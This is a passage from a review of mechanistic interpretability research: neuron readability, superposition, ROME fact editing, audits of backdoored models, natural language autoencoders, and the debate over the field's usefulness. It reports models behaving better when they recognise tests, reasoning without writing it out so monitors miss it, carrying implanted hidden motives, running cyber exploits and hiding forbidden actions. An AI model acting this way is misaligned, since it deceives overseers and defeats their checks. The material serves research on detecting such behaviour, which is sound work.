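Some comparisons favor parts other than neurons or sparse autoencoder features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. The principal components accounted for more of the network's behavior and were easier to interpret. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that rotating a layer at random destroys most of its detectors, because principal components are not random directions. AlexNet is also much older than the models in the 2026 studies, and Cammarata argues that architectural changes since then have made neurons more readable. The result is therefore weaker evidence against neurons in current language models than against neurons in general.

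*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a language model's basic units should accurately explain its activations and remain clear when the text changes. Neither neurons nor learned features fully met both requirements, and the paper reports better results in Gemma and Llama models with its own units.

Other researchers start from neurons and split them further. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, which analyzes a model's weights without running any text through it. They noticed that when a neuron has one coherent meaning, its weights line up strongly with a few words in the vocabulary and weakly with the rest. ROTATE searches a neuron's weights for directions that show this pattern, and the researchers call these directions vocabulary channels. If many neurons contain several distinct channels, a single label per neuron will leave out part of what those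 neurons do, even if one channel dominates most of the time.

### Overlap in the residual stream

Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, that wouldn't remove superposition from a model altogether. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons that all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for every dimension. Their output vectors have to overlap, and if each neuron has its own meaning, the stream can carry far more concepts than it has dimensions. The same thing happens in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, where the stored vector has no neurons of its own.

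The overlap makes it hard to read circuits directly from the weights. Suppose a neuron for Colorado writes (1, 0.2) and a later neuron for pianos reads along (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.4, which looks like a meaningful connection from Colorado to pianos. But the connection may exist only because the stream has too few dimensions to keep the two separate, and it has little effect if the later neuron's gate stays closed on texts about Colorado.

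*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Turner and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of features would have this problem, because the features would still pass information through the same narrow stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they joined were never active together. To study the problem in a simpler setting, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored its connections by how much they change the output and whether they help or hurt its predictions. Tracing a single prompt avoids most of the problem, because it includes only the parts active on that prompt.

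## What circuit analysis has been used for, and the dispute over its value

Many researchers who study circuits want practical results as well as understanding. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list goals that include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behavior, changing how they behave, and predicting what they will do in new situations. They say the field has "considerable distance to cover" before it meets most of these goals. An early test of usefulness was whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps researchers change that fact.

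### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing experiments with ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model. ROME edits the output weights $W$ of one MLP layer:

$$W' = W + u\,v^{\top}$$

If the layer's neurons have activations $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by $u\,(v \cdot k)$. ROME picks $v$ so that $v \cdot k$ is large for the subject of the fact and small for other subjects. It picks $u$ so that the model gives the new answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, because tracing effects were largest in the early layers on average.

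The average hides a lot of variation. For many facts, causal tracing points to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore checked whether an edit works better at a layer where tracing locates that particular fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. One edit, for example, moved the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability $p$ of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

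$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

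These figures are less informative than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing the true answer or making the model more confident in it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the researchers added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway.

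Editing a layer can change a fact the model recalls even if that layer doesn't store it, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layers 5 to 9 together add 4 to the logit of "Spain", and layer 15 adds nothing relevant. An edit that makes layer 15 add 10 to the logit of "Sweden" changes the answer, although layer 15 did not store the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

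Their result also weakens a common test of whether a component is responsible for a behavior, which is to change the component and see whether the behavior changes. A change in behavior is much better evidence if the same intervention elsewhere has less effect. Radford and colleagues, for example, changed the tone of generated reviews by fixing the value of the sentiment unit, but didn't report what happens when other units are fixed instead.

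Causal tracing did help in choosing which token to target. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average with that token than with others. The experiments covered only short factual statements in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Neurons as detectors and audit tools

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether a model's own neurons could do jobs that usually require a trained tool. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that most activate each one, automated descriptions of it, and the words it promotes according to the Jacobian lens.

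The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when there are no labelled examples yet. The researchers also steered models with the vectors that neurons write to the residual stream, and this worked about as well as trained methods.

To audit models, researchers compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Other researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger for some behavior) or emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more widely. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behavior, but it requires access to the weights of both models, which an outside auditor may not have.

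Shone and Dunlap also examined models after "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on a test of that knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it.

These uses depend on knowing what individual neurons respond to and write, but most of them don't require a complete circuit.

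### Describing activations in words

Another recent method skips circuits altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measured accuracy as

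$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average vector}}$$

The trained pairs reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the reconstructor's error is 30% of what it would be if it ignored the description and always produced the average.

This score does not require a description to be readable or true. The researchers kept the text readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language. The descriptions still contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighboring tokens is more likely to be true.

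The researchers tested some descriptions by changing the model's activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time.

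The method has also helped researchers find a fault in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a test on a model with an implanted hidden motive. Auditors who had the descriptions, but not the training data, identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Even with this improvement, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. If half of all models had such a motive, and auditors found it 15% of the time with no false alarms, a clean audit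 would lower the chance of a hidden motive only from 50% to 46%.

Another limit is that the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

### The argument that networks are too complex

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could explain the model, the model could presumably have been far smaller. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

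This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against explaining a single behavior, such as Llama's choice between two verb forms. But the point about unusual cases applies even to single behaviors, since the rule behind the name circuit, for instance, doesn't cover sentences that repeat both names.

The comparison with the weather also has a limit. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have more access to and control over AI systems than biological ones. Researchers can record every activation in a model and rerun the same input with one number changed.

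Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, and a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. That study found components involved in one task, but they explained less when the task's format changed slightly. Saliency maps are a less fair example, because Olah meant the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude them.

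As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model without tracing how the model computes them. The sentiment direction is one such pattern.

### Judging methods by practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of the record but drew a milder conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had given up complete reverse engineering as their own goal. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task on current models that resembles it, and try the simplest methods first.

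Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt describing a test and one describing a real situation, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that in such experiments it is hard to be sure that the change comes from reduced awareness of the test and not from a side effect of the intervention.

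The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. The team spent the first half of 2024 making the autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, but did not learn whether this made them more useful. It got clearer answers from practical tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want.

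Good results on a practical task can still be misleading. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Tasks can also test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behavior.

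One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from deep science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. The post partly accommodates the objection by allowing researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time (the team aims for two weeks) before they look for a task to check what they found.

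### Whether full understanding has come closer

In October 2026, ten months after the DeepMind post, Cammarata argued that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability "may be far better" than he had feared. He reasoned that if most neurons already have one main function, researchers can study the network directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. He described the retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he felt he mostly understood. He reported similar results for neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but presented the overall argument as a working hypothesis.

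This is directly relevant to DeepMind's reasons for changing course, because Nanda and colleagues had listed superposition among the main obstacles. They also listed self-repair and the growing complexity of models that use tools and work through many steps. Readable neurons don't remove either obstacle, and the large number of neurons is also still a problem.

Replying to the new work on neurons, testingthewaters noted that it is unknown whether the techniques apply to AI companies' models with unpublished designs. They also recalled that Elhage and colleagues had hoped to anticipate problems in models not yet built, a goal far beyond accurately describing the neurons of an existing model.

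### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best-known advocate of full decomposition, has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

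The team wants monitors that inspect activations, partly because reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is that models have already seriously misbehaved. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did, and the model's own account may be incomplete or wrong. These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that full decomposition is impossible.

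### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Researchers can test some of the disputed points, including whether neurons have one main function, whether an explanation still holds on unusual inputs, and whether an interpretability tool beats a simpler method at a given task. The evidence on neurons has changed since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, but the answer still depends on whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what it writes to later layers. Whether anyone will be able to reverse engineer a large model completely is also a factual question, but no current experiment can settle it. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out the possibility.

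The dispute over the field's value is partly about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Subtracting a vector from Claude's activations was useful, but Hendrycks and Hiscott could count it as a success for their alternative, and Nanda and colleagues say it isn't mechanistic interpretability. It could qualify under looser definitions.

Other disagreements are about priorities. The DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives within two to five years. Someone who expects it to take much longer could accept the same measurements and still prefer long-term research.

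People also differ over how much assurance they want. Partial methods can reveal a hidden goal, but they can't show that a model has none. Full reverse engineering originally appealed to researchers partly because it might rule out deception, an aim Nanda now considers too narrow for the field. Those who think only a guarantee against deception would make advanced AI safe have a reason to keep pursuing one, even if success is unlikely.
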